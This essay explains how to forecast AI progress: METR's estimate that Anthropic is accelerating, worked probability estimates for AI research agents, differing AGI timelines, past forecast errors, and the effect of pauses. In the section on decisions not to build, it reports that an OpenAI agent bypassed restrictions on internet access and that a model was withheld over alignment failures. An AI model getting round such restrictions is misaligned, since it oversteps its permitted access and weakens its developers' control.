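There are some reasons to trust that judgment. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year. People whose findings contradict their expectations are less likely to have read those expectations into the data.

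Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed and of where it stands against that policy. That analysis would be most useful if it included the evidence on bottlenecks that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

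### Why the public index looks steadier

Epoch's index of the best public models has risen along a nearly straight line since September 2024, with no sign of a doubling in late 2025. Epoch's and METR's findings can both be right, mainly because they cover different models. METR's figures include three unreleased models, one that finished training in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October. When METR added the newest internal results, the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

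With only the public models, Anthropic's record looks like a one-time jump. The company calculated that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was only about one point above the trend. The record looks like sustained acceleration only when the newer unreleased models are included, so the public index should show faster progress once Anthropic releases models of that strength. If it doesn't, METR's estimate will look less convincing.

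Another difference is that Epoch's line tracks the best model from any company. Suppose Anthropic was 5 points behind the leader in October 2025 and drew level a year later, while the leading score rose by 14 points. Anthropic would have gained 19 points, or 1.36 times as many, with no acceleration at the frontier. Naam thinks much of the company's measured speed-up was this kind of catching up. METR also lists unusually slow growth at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as a reason its estimate might be too high.

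The indexes also use different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index has more programming and agentic tasks, while Epoch's has more mathematics. If AI research mostly speeds up work that software can check, an index with more programming tasks would rise faster without a matching rise in general capability.

### Whether the loop is too weak

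Ramez Naam, who doubts the extrapolations of METR's time horizons, accepts that AI is speeding up research. But in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He distinguishes AI that makes human researchers more productive, which already exists, from AI that improves itself without them, which he expects eventually. He thinks even self-improving AI would run into diminishing returns and would not lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

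Naam's estimate can be consistent with an r of around 1, because the calculation of r assumes that doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. That happens only when AI does all the research. While people still do essential parts of it, the same doubling adds much less. If r is 1, the loop is five times too weak when each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by 15 percent, and ten times too weak when it raises effort by 7 percent. The disagreement between the two estimates is then mostly about how close AI is to doing the parts of research that people still do.

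OpenAI's internal data suggest that AI is not very close to doing research without human help. Between January and July 2026, its models completed without help only 86 percent of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent and nobody repaired them, a model would complete 20 such tasks in a row about 5 percent of the time. In his later post, Naam estimates that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

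These figures are strong evidence against fully autonomous research in the near future, but weaker evidence against acceleration. A researcher whose assistant fails on one short task in seven can still get a lot more done, because she can spot the failure and try again. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from this kind of assistance. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of research tasks, but the chart Naam cites shows none that it completed entirely by itself.

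Naam cites a rival explanation for the acceleration from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that much of it appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, experiments, data and practice environments for reinforcement learning. If Imas and Garicano are right, the acceleration will be less self-reinforcing and will depend more on how long investors keep paying.

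In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the missing parts of research directly. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and both models now have stronger successors. Still, the agents failed where someone has to judge whether a result answers the question, and automatic checks are hardest to write for that step.

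If people have to keep making that judgment, their time will limit how much AI can contribute, however many agents a company runs in parallel. Suppose a task would take a researcher five hours, and she needs half an hour to set it up for an agent and check the result. Agents can then multiply her output on such tasks by at most ten. Better agents would raise this limit if they took less of her time, even if the number of human researchers never grew.

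## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Compute, data, algorithms and research effort could each speed up or slow down over the next few years, and nobody can project any of them precisely. A useful forecast therefore gives a probability rather than a single date. The easiest way to build one is first to choose a capability and a date, then extend the past trend, adjust it for expected changes in the inputs, and finally widen the range in case the calculation is wrong.

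### Choosing the capability and the date

A vague target can make a forecast worthless. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt had to clarify what that meant before he could estimate its probability at about 6 percent. He also wished that Anthropic had predicted intermediate steps, because people could have checked those sooner.

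Even "AI research" is too vague a term for a forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. A system could soon do most of the coding in AI research and still be poor at deciding what to test.

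A better target comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on how the company's agents handle real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. In the example below, we forecast whether that rate will reach 90 percent by the end of 2028.

### Extending the trend

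This forecast projects the odds of success, because a success rate that kept rising by 22 percentage points every seven months would pass 100 percent in 2028. A success rate of 13 percent means odds of 0.15 (13 successes for every 87 failures), and 35 percent means odds of 0.54, so the odds rose 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds keep rising at that rate, the success rate will reach 87 percent (odds of 7) by the end of 2027 and 90 percent (odds of 9) in early 2028. The ECI's S-shaped curve also implies that the odds grow by a constant factor when capability rises steadily.

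A trend based on two data points is unreliable, though. On tasks of two to four hours, the agents improved from 23 to 46 percent. Extended in the same way, that rate also reaches 87 percent at the end of 2027, after which the agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This is hardly plausible, so at least one of the two trends will have to change. With a longer record, a forecaster could choose the curve that best predicts data left out of the fit, as Epoch AI did when it tested for acceleration.

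### Three cases to the end of 2028

The trend will continue only if the inputs keep growing as they have so far. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. The table below uses that assumption, with 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute corresponding to the current gain of 14 ECI points a year. The starting points are October 2026 for OpenAI's tasks and GPT-6 Astra's September score of 166 for the index. All the numbers are illustrative.

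| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Total growth by end of 2028 | Best ECI score, end of 2027 | Success on 4–8 hour tasks, end of 2027 | Success reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows | 6-fold | 50-fold | 178 | 75% | autumn 2028 |
| Trends hold | 15-fold | 350-fold | 185 | 87% | early 2028 |
| AI research speeds itself up | 225-fold | 125,000-fold | 203 | 99% | mid-2027 |

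In the first case, training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and algorithms improve 2.4-fold a year instead of threefold because half of their gain depends on scale. At the end of 2027, agents would still fail a quarter of these tasks, so researchers would have to check all of the agents' work. If trends hold, agents would fail an eighth. The two cases would be hard to distinguish using the index, because they would differ by only 7 points and the 90 percent interval for a single model can be more than 6 points wide.

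In the third case, progress is twice as fast, which is the pace METR estimates for Anthropic so far. If training compute still grew fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve 45-fold. Agents would complete nearly every task of this length by the end of 2027, and researchers would need longer tasks to measure further progress. If each generation of AI then sped up research even more, progress would be faster than the table shows.

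The forecast could also be too high. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old pace when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. At 1.4 times the old pace, the index would reach 192 at the end of 2027 instead of 203.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, reports forecasts of an even larger speed-up. In it, 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record on general forecasting questions) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists gave this a median chance of 20 percent and the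 superforecasters 8 percent. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, they gave 20.5 and 18 percent. So the superforecasters' lower estimate came largely from doubt that AI would get that good at research.

### Allowing for a wrong model

All three cases reach 90 percent before 2029, so taken literally the calculation makes success certain, which is far too confident. The average success rate combines kinds of work with very different results. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If more than one task in ten needs a kind of judgment that current training doesn't supply, the average can never reach 90 percent, however much effective compute grows. OpenAI might also give its agents harder work as they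 improve, or change how it estimates success.

A forecaster might give the three cases probabilities of 35, 45 and 20 percent, and then allow for such problems by giving the target a 50 percent chance in the first case, 75 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third. The overall probability is

0.35 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.69

These inputs are illustrative too, and someone who thinks that judgment is the main obstacle should choose lower ones.

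Members of the AI Futures Project make similar corrections to their own model. The model gave a 70 percent chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. An earlier model put a similar milestone in December 2028, but Eli Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown errors. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

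### Why published dates differ

Forecasts of human-level AI range from 2028 to the next century, largely because they are about different achievements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of experts and published their latest dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The website Metaculus combines its members' forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024).

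| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | No deliberate slowdown (made explicit in August) | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a text-only Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a video game | None | August 2028 |
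| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, does well on academic and programming tests, and assembles a model car | None | October 2032 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
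| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2116 |

Kokotajlo's date is for coding, where AI is making some of its fastest progress. FRI's experts gave a date for all non-physical occupations, including the one where AI progresses most slowly, so they could agree with Kokotajlo about coding and still give a much later date. Their date also assumes that AI reaches this point before 2100, which they gave a median chance of only 80 percent. Without this assumption, the chance reaches 50 percent later, some time after 2050.

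The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, and definitions can't explain the gap, because doing every task and doing every occupation are nearly the same achievement. Many respondents evidently had no stable view of the date, so the survey is better evidence of how uncertain researchers are than of when AI will reach either milestone.

The AI Futures Project gets its early date by extrapolating how much AI helps programmers. If AI now makes them u times as productive, full automation corresponds to U times, and the gain above 1 doubles every d months, then

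months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which put the date 21 months later, in May 2028. Lowering u to 1.04, roughly his lower bound for the current effect, moves the date to spring 2030. Keeping u at 2 but shortening the doubling time d to 3.5 months, a figure derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, moves it to November 2027.

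The group found it encouraging that two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. But all three methods rely on the same model of how effective compute grows, so an error in that model would shift all three dates together. A stricter milestone also changes the date considerably. In a February 2026 note on METR's website, Thomas Kwa used a simplified version of the group's model to predict that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032.

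All these forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, which led many people to expect faster progress, according to Zvi. In the spring, Todd expected something like AGI in three to four years if existing trends continued, or in one to two if progress accelerated. After the report, he extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Naam's figures for real research tasks suggest slower progress.

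A moderate change to the forecast seems right. METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. In the example above, the report is a good reason to raise the third case from 10 percent to 20, but not to drop the other two.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

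Panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 FRI tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, FRI said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

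*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Kokotajlo's group published the scenario in April 2025, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it. In it, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives in early 2028. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

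The group thought the scenario's section on early 2026, about automated coding, was very accurate, but that the next section was more of a miss. China had not consolidated its AI projects as predicted, and American companies' security was probably worse than in the scenario. The biggest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey the group had chosen to measure it.

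Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), erred in both directions. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. These errors, like those in *AI 2027*, suggest that society's response to AI is harder to predict than AI's technical progress.

Someone who knows that panels underestimated past benchmarks may want to move every new date earlier. The record supports this less than the number of misses suggests, because the misses often have a common cause. Reasoning models, for example, raised scores on many tests at once. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information about bias as

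n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten benchmark forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so they may have corrected, or overcorrected, a bias in their earlier forecasts. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report, described the change as a delay from 2027 to the early 2030s. Three months after publishing the new model, Kokotajlo moved his own median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

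The date in a scenario may not be its authors' best guess. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and other members of the group expected things to take longer. Scoring *AI 2027* as a failed prediction for the whole group would therefore be unfair, although its title may lead people to do so.

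Some predictions are still open. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute. METR's November tests showed no such slowdown on work that software can check, but the prediction also covers 2027.

### Decisions not to build

Progress can also fall short of a technical forecast because developers choose to pause work or withhold a model. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, and in September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access. It then withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before public release because of what Zvi, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. These decisions are not evidence that OpenAI had reached a limit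 on what it could build.

Short pauses hardly affect a forecast for 2028. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-week pause would lower the forecast by about half a point, which is too little to measure with the index. If no leading company made progress for six months, the forecast would fall by 7 points. Some of that loss might be temporary, because chip factories and researchers could keep working during a pause in training, and developers could then catch up quickly. A permanent cap on training compute would have a much larger effect, since the gap between the capped and uncapped trends would widen every year.

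A shelved release matters more for forecasts about public models than for forecasts about what companies can build. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November.

Calls for restraint have had no visible effect on the pace so far. In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down while METR was investigating his company's acceleration, as ETV Bharat notes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Later that month, leading technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that lets them meet and agree on safety standards.

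Binding limits would need a law, or an agreement that companies could enforce against one another. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, makes large developers publish safety plans and report incidents but does not cap training compute. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since proposed five elements for AI legislation in a second essay.

OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a measure for pacing progress. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so Chinchilla's 13.9 percent corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2. This measure would track pretraining but could miss gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone might leave developers free to improve their models in other ways.

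A forecaster should therefore estimate both what would happen without deliberate restraint and what will happen overall. The AI Futures Project adopted the first estimate as its standard in August 2026, after discovering that its members had been making different assumptions. In the example, suppose there is a 15 percent chance of a strict limit, which would cut the chance of reaching the target from 69 to 30 percent. The overall chance is then 0.85 × 69 + 0.15 × 30, or about 63 percent.

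The 30 percent has to describe the effect of the limit itself. Governments are more likely to impose one if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so AI might be more capable in the futures with a limit than in those without, even if the limit slows it down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this confusion between "if" and "because" as a known flaw of conditional forecasts. Forecasters can avoid it by running the same model twice, with identical assumptions about technology, and cutting compute in only one run.
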